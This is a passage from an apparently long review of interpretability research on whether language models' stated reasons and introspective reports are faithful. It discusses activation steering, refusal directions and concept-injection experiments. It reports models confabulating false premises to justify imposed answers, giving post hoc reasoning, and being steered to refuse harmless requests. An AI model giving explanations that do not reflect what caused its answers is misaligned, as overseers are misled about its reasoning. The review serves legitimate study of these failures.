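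Better models probably account for some of this improvement, but the errors were also different. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that a reader can check against a specific passage, calculation or citation, ranging from typos to percentages that add up to more than 100. To catch the errors in Dycke and Gurevych's dataset, a reviewer has to notice that a conclusion no longer follows from the results. The 15% to 21% in *ProReviewer* came from systems using a 2026 model, which suggests that the type of error matters a great deal. None of these studies tested models from the same generation as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so their detection rates may not apply to those models.

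A high detection rate is less convincing when a reviewer makes many comments. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, but it made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Litvak did not measure false positives or report the models' comments on the unaltered papers. If a model objects to the sample in every psychology paper, it will appear to find a planted sampling error. Reviewing the original paper as well, and discounting any comment that appears in both reviews, would remove such cases. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

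Other evidence on generic criticism is mixed. Xi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Du and colleagues that found superficial, "paper-unspecific" critiques in model-written reviews. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured how many criticisms reviewers of the same paper shared. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Across those two years, the overlap between two reviews of the same paper was 4.5 percentage points higher when a detector flagged both as model-written or model-edited than when it flagged neither.

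Two reviewers may share a criticism because both use a stock complaint or because both noticed the same real problem. Comparing reviews of different papers helps to distinguish these explanations, since stock complaints should appear in reviews of any paper. In a smaller sample, Gusev found about 11% overlap between reviews of the same paper and 0.4% between reviews of different papers. This suggests that most criticisms had some connection to the paper. But the matching rule required two criticisms to concern the same part of a paper, so it may have missed stock complaints attached to different details.

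### Reproducing the flaw and repairing it

Models have also helped to find serious flaws in widely used software. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the developers of the programming language PHP released emergency fixes in October 2026 for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models. We can't tell from such cases how often a model's reports are right, because we rarely hear about the suspicions that researchers checked and discarded.

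Security researchers can test a reported flaw by running the program. They look for an input that makes the program misbehave. A sanitizer, a tool that monitors a running program for errors such as illegal memory access, can then show where the failure occurs. Cichoń and Dmitruk used a sanitizer to reproduce 133 of the vulnerabilities in their collection.

Hu and colleagues point out that a successful reproduction shows that a flaw exists, but not that the report describes it correctly. The function that Sonnet 4.5 reviewed would fail on the right input, which would appear to confirm the model's verdict. A developer would see that the model had blamed the wrong line only if the sanitizer showed that the failure occurred at `strncpy`.

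Another test is to repair only the named flaw. If the developer makes the `sprintf` call safe and runs the same input again, the program will still fail at `strncpy`, whereas repairing `strncpy` will stop the failure. A bad repair can also stop the failure, for example by rejecting the input before it reaches the faulty code or by disabling a feature, so the developer should try variations of the input and check that the program still does its normal work.

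These experiments test the program, so they show whether the report is true but not why the model made it. A model that named `strncpy` as the flaw in every function would still pass whenever `strncpy` was at fault.

The distinction matters less when a system tests its suspicions and reports only those that hold up. Even if its initial guesses come from a general sense that something is wrong, the tests will eliminate most of the false ones, so the final report will depend on the flaw. Zubeldia and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7 on its own with the same model in Claude Code, where it could write and run programs to check its suspicions. With the same kind of detailed instructions, the share of numerical errors it caught in astrophysics papers rose from 79% to 91%, although the margins of error overlap. The model did no better on general problems such as a contradiction between a paper's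 abstract and body, which a calculation usually can't settle.

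## What reasons does a model give when its decision is set from inside?

When a model cites line 12 as the reason for its verdict on a program, it is hard to establish what produced the verdict. Experimenters can avoid this problem by producing the verdict themselves. They keep the prompt fixed, steer the model's activations towards a decision, and read the reasons it gives. Suppose the program is harmless and they steer the model towards "unsafe". If the model then cites line 12, it has named a line that was already in the program but did not cause the verdict. Unlike a hint in the prompt, steering adds nothing to the text that the model could cite.

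A faithful explanation wouldn't have to mention the steering, which the model may be unable to recognise. It could just say that the code seems unsafe but that no particular line makes it seem so.

### Steering towards the wrong answer

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used this design on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic puzzles, social behaviour and sport. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

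Cox and colleagues computed the difference between the model's average activations at that final colon, before it had written any reasoning, for questions it went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". On most tasks, the resulting direction predicted the answer to new questions with an AUROC above 0.9. On the logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88, so the models probably worked out much of the answer to those while writing.

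An early answer that predicts the final one may still have no influence on it. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning post hoc if it comes after the conclusion is already guaranteed. A forum post, *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, also requires the early answer to influence the final one. To test this, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the opposite answer at every token it wrote. This changed the answer in more than half of cases. Steering along random directions of the same length also changed many answers, but always fewer, and the effect generally levelled off near 50%, as it would if the model had started to guess.

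They then had GPT-5-mini judge the reasoning behind the wrong answers on two points, whether it contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one false premise | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In the prompt for one case of confabulation, the golfer Mel had finished above Ada. The steered model wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada could have come first. In a case of non-entailment, a model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In a response that the judge classed as hallucination, a model defended wishing to be disabled with a rambling passage about "choyevness".

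Cox and colleagues plot each category's share against steering strength, and hallucination generally makes up more of the total as steering gets stronger. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from across the models and strengths, the judge classed 108 (54%) as hallucination, 47 (23.5%) as confabulation and 40 (20%) as non-entailment. It called the other five sound, which must be a mistake because the answers were wrong. On a second pass, it gave 81.5% of the answers the same label. Some labels are also debatable. One answer labelled "confabulation" rested on the claim that telling on people is whistleblowing, which is a generous description rather than an invented fact.

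The confabulations most resemble ordinary explanations, because they are coherent and use details from the question. Cox and colleagues argue that these responses show intact reasoning, since the model has to pick a falsehood that supports the imposed answer. But it is unclear whether the falsehood only justifies the answer or also helps cause it. Steering may have made the model misread the golf result, and the misreading may then have led it to say "yes". In that case, the written reasoning would be a cause of the answer, though not the first one.

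In the non-entailment cases, the answer changed while the premises stayed correct, which suggests that the steering bypassed the reasoning. However, the steering continued until the last token, so it may just have pushed the model to write "yes" or "no" at the end. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. Another check would be to paste the confabulated reasoning into an unsteered run and see whether the model still gives the wrong answer. They did something similar with subtly wrong reasoning written by GPT-5. It changed between 52% and 78% of answers about anachronisms, but only between 10% and 38% of answers about social behaviour. A false premise can therefore change the answer, at least on some tasks.

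The direction seems to represent something quite general. When Cox and colleagues converted it into words, the top results for anachronisms included "impossible", and nothing suggests that it encoded the particular objects or dates in a question. The model apparently started with a general verdict and drew details from the prompt to fit it. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar result in three model families. Steering a direction that marks an answer choice as correct made the models confabulate reasoning for that choice. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on step-by-step mathematics.

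### Refusing for lack of knowledge or for safety

Refusals can be used to test whether steering also affects the *kind* of reason a model gives, because a model can decline requests on different grounds. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of four similar requests. In one example, the user asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, which doesn't exist, or of a named neighbour, which is private. In the two matching requests that a model should answer, the user asks for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

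For each type of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the activations for answerable requests from those for refused ones to get a direction. The two directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. If each is split into a shared and a distinctive part, as with the vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics, the distinctive part makes up 10% to 15% of its squared length. The shared part promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

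Son and colleagues separately added the directions for missing knowledge and safety while the models read requests they normally answer. Both directions increased refusals, strongly in a Llama model, moderately in a Qwen model and weakly in a Gemma model. So the direction for missing knowledge can make a model decline a question it knows how to answer. They give one example of how the directions affect the stated reasons, but no count. On one matched pair of requests, adding the distinctive part of the knowledge direction moved the wording towards uncertainty, while the distinctive part of the safety direction moved it towards safety.

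In the "commit-then-specify" account of refusal, the model first commits to refusing and then settles the grounds in later layers, where the difference between the two types becomes pronounced. This may be right about the wording, but it is incomplete, because something about the request must have led the model to refuse. The account doesn't establish whether the later layers retrieve that original ground or choose a suitable one.

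### Counting the reasons

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, counted the reasons that steered models gave. They built eleven directions from requests that a model should decline or tends to decline for different reasons, then added each direction while three models responded to 200 prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction led the model to refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones, so the choice of direction hardly affected whether the model refused.

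The choice of direction mattered much more for the reason the model gave. For each direction, Joad and colleagues steered the model on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused without steering, and had a language model classify the responses. A response counts as "capability" if the model cited its own nature or limits, "safety" if it cited harm, law or ethics, and "unclear" if it said it didn't understand the request. The table gives the most common type for five of the directions, with its share of the responses.

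| Requests used to build the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | Capability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Need abilities the model lacks | Capability, 100% | Unclear, 40% | Capability, 84% |
| Leave out necessary information | Unclear, 76% | Unclear, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Ask for hate speech | Safety, 72% | Safety, 88% | Safety, 100% |
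| Ask for professional advice | Safety, 100% | Safety, 88% | Safety, 100% |

These figures need a baseline, because a model may give safety reasons for harmful requests whichever direction it is steered in. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 unsteered models. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own.

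The three steered models were not in this survey, but Joad and colleagues also report unsteered figures for Gemma 2 9B. On 50 harmful prompts, it gave safety reasons 26 times and capability reasons 6 times. Compared with either baseline, a rise to 100% capability reasons is very large. The safety reasons in the bottom two rows are weaker evidence of steering's effect, since the models might have given most of them without it. A tendency to give safety reasons by default may also explain why the direction for treating the model as a person mostly produced safety reasons in Llama and Qwen.

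The directions could also reflect the topics of the requests rather than the type of refusal. To test this, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 32 requests used to build a direction, keeping the subject but inviting a different kind of refusal. They rebuilt the direction from the rewritten requests and used it to steer Gemma on the same 50 prompts. Four of the six rewritings shifted Gemma's reasons towards the intended kind. Turning safety requests into capability requests raised the number of capability reasons from 6 to 26. Turning three other kinds of request into safety requests raised the number of safety reasons from 26 to 30, 31 and 33. The remaining two rewritings, which turned safety requests into unclear ones or into requests for unsupported media, did not shift the reasons towards the intended kind.

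Only the rise from 6 to 26 is clearly too large to be chance. But the comparison may understate the effect, because the "before" figures come from the unsteered model rather than from steering with the original direction. Steering with an original safety direction might make unclear or capability reasons much less common than they are in the unsteered model, in which case the two apparent failures could be partial successes.

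### Where the particulars come from

One prompt asked about procedures for human taxidermy. Without steering, Gemma replied that this was illegal. When steered with the direction rebuilt from capability requests, it replied that as an AI it could not act in the real world, "including taxidermy". The direction determined the kind of reason Gemma gave, which still mentioned taxidermy because the prompt did.

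This could mislead an experimenter who only swapped the topic of the request. If the request were about embalming, the model would presumably mention embalming, and its explanation would look content-specific. But it would still give the same reason, that an AI can't act in the real world, which doesn't explain a refusal to *describe* a procedure. The experimenter has to check separately whether the topic the model names and the reason it gives depend on the request.

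Specific details in a model's explanation can also come from the steering direction. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered towards refusing professional advice added that it was not a lawyer. Another direction made the model refuse to write anything "sexually suggestive", although neither of the two prompts in these examples mentioned sex. These details probably came from the requests that Joad and colleagues used to build the directions. A detail that doesn't fit the request is therefore a useful warning that the stated reason may be unfaithful, though even a good fit is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

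In ordinary use, the request sets the model's internal state, so the reason the model gives may well be correct. In an example without steering from Joad and colleagues, Gemma refused on safety grounds when asked how to erase evidence from a crime scene, but asked for clarification when the user spoke only of getting rid of "the stuff at the place". Each response suited its request. The steering results show that a model can give the same kinds of reasons when the request doesn't warrant them. An ordinary reason could therefore be right without the model having identified what caused its decision, though the results don't show that ordinary reasons are usually wrong.

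### Does this happen without steering?

Steering may put a model into states that never arise naturally, and its explanations in those states may tell us nothing about its explanations in ordinary ones. The strengths that Cox and colleagues used lend this concern some support. In their formula, a strength of 1 would move the average "no" activation to the average "yes" activation. They used strengths from 2 to 20 at every token, and the models more often failed to give a readable answer at high strengths. The Gemma model that refused nearly every harmless request was not in a normal state either.

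The directions are less artificial than the strengths, since they come from ordinary runs and, in the study by Cox and colleagues, predict ordinary answers. More importantly, similar explanations occur without steering. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind* (2026) describes 2,763 responses in which models followed a document containing a false answer. One document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and a Llama model supported this by claiming to have found a village called The Hague in Nebraska. The estimated rate of such inventions for Llama 4 Maverick was about 9% after correction for false positives. Something similar to non-entailment also occurred without steering, when a Gemini model reasoned that a document was wrong and then gave that document's answer.

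The false document is still a kind of bait, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, used ordinary questions. They asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and justified it each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of question pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0% and DeepSeek R1 5.3%. These rates are far lower than the effects of steering, which is a reason not to treat steering results as estimates of how often ordinary explanations fail.

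The evidence is less settled for models trained to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues steered one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, they changed hardly any more answers than steering along random directions did. This held even for anachronisms, where the early activations predicted the answer well. The written reasoning may matter more in such models, or this form of steering may not suit them. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found that the written reasoning of reasoning models is often post hoc on analytical and common-sense problems, but that models trained to imitate a reasoning model rely heavily on theirs. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that 58.0% of the detected mismatches between a model's reasoning and its internal answer came after that answer had settled, while the text still seemed to show deliberation.

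An experimenter could test the objection more directly by copying in the direction's value from a run in which the model was about to answer "yes", instead of adding a multiple of the direction. If the model still invented a premise to support the answer, the strength of the steering would be a less likely explanation.

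## Can a model say which concept was injected, or only that one was?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, describes an experiment on nine Claude models. Lindsey injected a concept such as "bread", then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The experiments that steered models towards refusals or wrong answers didn't ask the models about the steering. A model can be right that there was an injection but wrong about the concept, so Lindsey's experiment can measure detection and identification separately.

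### Lindsey's experiment

The prompt introduced the user as a researcher who could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey filled in "Ok." as the model's reply, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model wrote its answer. He used 50 concept vectors, each made by the subtraction described earlier for "bread".

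Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. The claim could not come after the name. In one answer that broke this rule, the model denied detecting anything, remarked that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters. It could have inferred the concept from its own odd wording.

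Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When an injection was too weak, models usually denied detecting anything. When it was too strong, the concept could dominate their answers. For example, one model injected with "dust" described a faint speck of dust. Sometimes the concept affected an answer even as the model denied detecting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

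Lindsey set four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy:** the model describes its internal state correctly.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the influence runs through the network's activations, not through text that the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents the fact that it is in that state, and the description derives from this representation.

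The fourth criterion is the hardest to test because of word promotion. A model steered towards "love" may say it is thinking about love without first registering anything about itself. Asking whether it detects an injected thought is a better test, because steering towards "love" does not in itself make "yes" more likely. But Lindsey regards a correct "yes" as only indirect evidence for this criterion.

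He also considers detection the more interesting result, because once a model has said that it detects a thought, steering would lead it to talk about the injected concept anyway. A trial counts toward the 20% success rate only if the model both detects the injection and names the concept correctly, so the rate can't show whether the name came from whatever detected the injection.

Other trials suggest that a model can report an injected thought even when the vector has no known meaning. Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, though only at a higher strength. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals. With both kinds of vector, the model named concepts, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no visible pattern.

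### Qwen's apples

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others. They injected each concept at a range of layers and strengths, then averaged each layer's results across strengths. The table shows the highest rates, as shares of coherent answers.

| Model | Detection | Correct identification | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
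| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) | 0 of 50 |

With only thirty sham trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%, but that is still far below 53.9%. Qwen detected injections most often when they were made at an early layer, but identified the concept most often when they were made at a late one. A late injection has fewer layers to pass through before the output, so it may promote the concept's word more directly.

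"Apple" was the most common wrong name for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong names and 21.3% of Llama's. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong names were still more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts injected on those trials.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The name a model gives may instead be a default guess, or the injection may make the right word more likely as the model writes. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people notice a reaction and then supply a plausible cause.

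The "apple" answers fit this account, but a general preference for the word doesn't fully explain them. Without any injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but 2% when asked for the first word that came to mind. With the injection prompt but no injection, the probability never exceeded 0.014% at any layer. Llama gave "apple" 0.01% when asked to name a word. Injection therefore seems to make "apple" more likely, for reasons nobody has explained. The grader's leniency towards related words also limits what we can conclude from the wrong names.

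### A bias towards "yes"

Injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lederman and Mahowald tested this with twenty plain questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. Qwen answered 18 of them correctly without an injection. With injections, it said yes less than 3% of the time on all but one of these. The exception was a question about whether it had a special interest in fruits, to which it said yes 22.7% of the time, and this may be related to the apples.

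Qwen agreed much more often when the question resembled the real one, which was whether Qwen itself had received an injection. In one control, the experimenter claimed that on half of the trials they were giving the model the feeling of having hands. With an injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen said that it could feel its hands 29% of the time, more often than it accepted the claim about Donald Trump and the cow. At many layers, it said yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself, though it had no information about the other model.

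Detection rates in this range of layers and strengths were between 30% and 60%, so a good part of the apparent detection may be a readiness to accept strange claims presented in this format. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because at the layers where Qwen reported injections in itself more often than in the other model, none of the controls reached the rate for real injections. Even at those layers, Qwen might be responding to anything irregular rather than to injections in particular, the question Singh and colleagues pursue.

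### Moving detection and identification separately

If the same process both detects a concept and identifies it, a change that affects one should usually affect the other. Lederman and Mahowald ran three further experiments to try to separate detection from identification.

In the first, they replaced the model's filled-in "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread." This hint helped identification more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in identification was 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its largest gain in detection was 11.4 points. Neither model reported an injection when the word appeared without one, so the odd reply alone did not cause them to report one.

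The hint gives away the answer, so it would help a model with faint access to the concept as well as one with none. Writing "Milk." while injecting "bread" would be more informative. If the model then said "milk", it would be taking the name from the text.

When the injection stopped at the end of the question, before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed. But Qwen mentioned the concept much less often for injections at layers 50 to 90, which suggests that many of the correct names at those layers had depended on the injection continuing to promote the word.

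At layers 20 to 40, however, where detection was highest, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Qwen didn't name the concept often, but when it did, the information had usually carried over from the prompt. This part of the result is less favourable to the content-agnostic account, since it shows that Qwen can produce the right name without continued steering.

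The last experiment measured how far into its answers Qwen named a concept. Wrong names, including "apple", came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. Qwen's claim to detect something was often clear from the first word. Lederman and Mahowald infer that Qwen tends to give a default guess early unless the continuing injection has time to overcome it.

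A model with partial access to the concept might also be slow to name it, because it might describe the concept first. When Lindsey injected "secrecy", Opus 4.1 never used the word but still described the concept, writing about concealment, hiddenness and privacy. Grading the 43 words Qwen wrote before correctly naming the concept would help show whether it approached the concept gradually or wrote nothing relevant until the word appeared.

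### Names without detection

Models can also name a concept that they would not have reported detecting. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a test that began Gemma3-27B's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". The model completed this with the right concept in 57.7% of trials, but claimed to detect an injection in only 39.5% when it wrote the whole answer itself.

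*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports a similar test on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, two models that carry a running memory of the text from word to word. After an injection of "lightning", both ranked it as the most likely next word, compared with 18,967th in one and 25,338th in the other without the injection. Across all the concepts tested, Mamba-3 ranked the right word first in 49 of 101 cases and Nemotron in 93 of 99. The experimenters supplied the "yes", so these figures measure only naming, and the injection could have produced them by directly raising the word's probability.

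Models can also report an injection without naming the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a version of Lindsey's prompt in which the experimenters said they would reward detection but penalise any mention of a concept. The models still detected injections at moderate rates without false alarms, so they weren't claiming to detect a thought merely to bring up the word.

Detection depends on which concept is injected. Gemma reported an injection 97% of the time when the concept was "trees" and never when it was "monuments". This is consistent with the content-agnostic account, because a model could detect some concepts more often than others and still be unable to tell from the detection which one was injected.

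### Injecting only into earlier text

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. They injected a concept into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening exchange, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. A transformer stores information about each word at every layer and uses it when processing later words. Because the text of the exchange was the same whatever they injected, the concept could affect the answer only through this stored information.

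They supplied the words "The answer is" and measured how likely the model was to continue with "yes". With no further help, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document explaining how a model could draw on its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

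The document raised false alarms by only 0.6 points, so it didn't simply make the model more likely to say yes. Filler text, a cheerful article about gardening and a history of human introspection all helped less when used with the same question, so the document's length and tone don't explain the effect either. But the result depends heavily on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document raised the false-alarm rate to 97%.

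Random noise of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for real concepts under the same prompts. Ferrara's objection to such controls applies here too, since random noise may disturb the model less.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had the model choose from their list of nine concepts by giving a number rather than a word, and they shuffled the list repeatedly. An injection that merely made the word "truth" more likely would not directly favour whichever number was beside it.

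The mutual information between the injected concept and the chosen one was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, out of a maximum of 3.17. With the document, the results for individual concepts differed greatly:

| Injected concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average, whatever was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
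| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model chose "programming" or "truth" three-quarters of the time, so its high scores on these two partly reflect default guesses. Its lower score on "love" is better evidence, because it chose "love" eight times as often when that was the injected concept as it did on average.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got these figures by converting the activations at layer 62 of 64 into word scores, rather than from the model's final answers. They used that layer because the information about the concept dropped sharply in the last two layers, so the model's written answers would have been less informative.

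Even so, a signal that showed only that some concept had been injected could not have produced this pattern, since it would have led to the same choices whichever concept was injected. By Lindsey's criteria, the choice is grounded in the injected concept, at least for some concepts. Whether the choice meets the fourth criterion is unclear.

### Is a lasting trace enough?

Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them. Suppose injecting "truth" into the opening exchange alters the information stored for those words. When the model later reads a numbered list that includes "truth", it draws on that stored information, which matches "truth" better than any other item, and chooses the corresponding number. It would do much the same if the earlier text had been about truth. The model does not have to represent that someone injected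 the concept. A separate signal that carries no information about which concept was injected could produce the "yes".

In a comment on the forum post *Introspection or entropy*, a member of the experiment's team calls the model's ability to identify the concept after steering stops a major source of evidence for introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they accept that an alarm and a lasting trace could together explain both of their results.

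The paper's data are mixed on whether detection and identification go together. Across 24 prompts, those that improved detection in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen also tended to improve identification, with a correlation of 0.68, which suggests that the two share a source. But in two larger models, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, neither statistically significant. In the smaller model, the prompt that produced the most information about the concept left detection at chance.

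Lasting traces are easy to produce. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right only 11.1% of the time, which is chance. The model's accuracy rose to 89.6% by the end of base training, long after the information was present in its activations.

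The classifier even worked on untrained networks with random weights. With strong injections, it found the right sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% after 256 more tokens, compared with about 11% without an injection. These traces concern the place of an injection, so they don't prove that a concept's identity persists in the same way, but they do show that a trace can persist in a network that can't recognise anything.

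Models can also use the trace of an injection to answer a specific question even when their "yes" to whether one occurred is uninformative. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that a general shift towards "yes" entirely explained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's apparent detections. Yet the model could identify, with up to 88% accuracy, which of ten sentences had received an injection.

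### An experiment that could decide

Morris and Plunkett describe the general difficulty in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An intervention can make a model report a state accurately without that state causing the report. To rule this out, an experimenter needs an intervention that could plausibly produce an accurate report only through that state.

Two of Lindsey's other experiments partly address this. In one, he injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to give the word it thought about while reading. All the models did both well above chance, so the injected concept hadn't replaced the text. But a model could answer the question about the word from a lasting trace of the concept, without recognising where the word came from.

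In the other experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident, but it did so less often if he had injected the concept "bread" into the earlier text. Injecting a different concept had a smaller effect, so the content of the injection influenced the model's judgement about itself. However, a simple comparison between the stored concept and the word in the reply could produce this result, and the model accepted the word as its own rather than recognising the injection.

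A more decisive experiment would compare an injected concept with one that the text had made equally prominent. Suppose the opening exchange mentions both music and truth but dwells on music, while the experimenter injects "truth". The experimenter adjusts the injection strength until a classifier can recover both concepts equally well from the stored information, then switches the injection off. The model is then asked either which concept the experimenter injected or which one the text discussed more, and it chooses its answer from a shuffled list. In half of the runs, the text dwells on truth and the experimenter injects "music".

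If the model merely reports whichever concept is more prominent, it should choose between "music" and "truth" in the same way for both questions. If it recognises the injection, it should answer "truth" to the first question and "music" to the second, and reverse both answers when the concepts swap roles. The text mentions both concepts so that the model can't identify the injected one by elimination. The model could still answer the second question correctly by rereading the text, so only the first tests whether it recognises the injection.

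## Does detection respond to the injection or to anything unusual?

If every trial in an injection experiment is either an injection or an ordinary run, a model that reports anything unusual will score as well as one that recognises injections. The concept the model names doesn't show which it is doing if, like Qwen's "apple", that concept has little to do with what the experimenter injected. To learn what triggers the report, experimenters need trials that are unusual for some other reason.

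### Making a model's state odd with words

Singh and colleagues added such trials to Lindsey's experiment. In their "gaslight" condition, they left the activations alone and put sentences in the prompt that pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it couldn't stop thinking about olives. They used 32 concepts and four open models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B. In the two-way test, a model had to say whether the experimenter had injected a thought or done nothing. In the three-way test, it could also answer that the experimenter had manipulated the prompt.

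Both Llama models could do the original task of telling injections from ordinary trials with either of two prompts. Gemma could do it only when the instructions took the form of a conversation, and Qwen couldn't do it with either prompt. All four models often labeled gaslight trials as injections, even in the three-way version, where a correct answer was available. With one prompt, the larger Llama model attributed real injections to prompt manipulation about as often as to injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports reflect at most a general sensitivity to irregularity, since some models mostly preferred one of the options.

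The two-way errors are partly excusable, because a user who tells a model that it can't stop thinking about olives has, in an everyday sense, tried to put a thought in its head. The three-way version removes this excuse but raises another problem, because a model could identify the gaslight trials by reading the prompt, without any access to its activations. A model that fails even at this may not have understood the task, in which case its errors are weak evidence about what it can detect. It would be useful to check whether the model can at least tell gaslight trials from ordinary ones.

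Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that some prompts probably produce internal states very similar to those an injection produces. If so, no model could always distinguish the two from its internal state alone.

### Having access to a state and representing it

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. *Privileged access* requires that the report depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input. *Second-order computation* requires that the report come from a representation of another representation, such as "my normal processing has been altered".

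An experiment by Ji-An and colleagues shows how a model can pass a test without privileged access to its own activations. They gave a model descriptions of everyday actions, each labelled according to the model's activations, and it labelled new descriptions well. But the labels came from a classifier trained to separate ethical from unethical actions, so the model could have succeeded by judging the actions themselves. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The new classifier still measured a definite property of the activations, but that property no longer corresponded to the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

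Injection experiments require privileged access by design, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But accuracy can't show that detection involves second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector exceeds a certain length. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without monitoring anything in their sense. They accept that success in their own three-way test wouldn't rule out such a rule either. Better evidence would come from cases where the cue gives the wrong answer, such as long vectors without an injection, and from signs that the model uses the signal for other purposes, such as hedging its answers.

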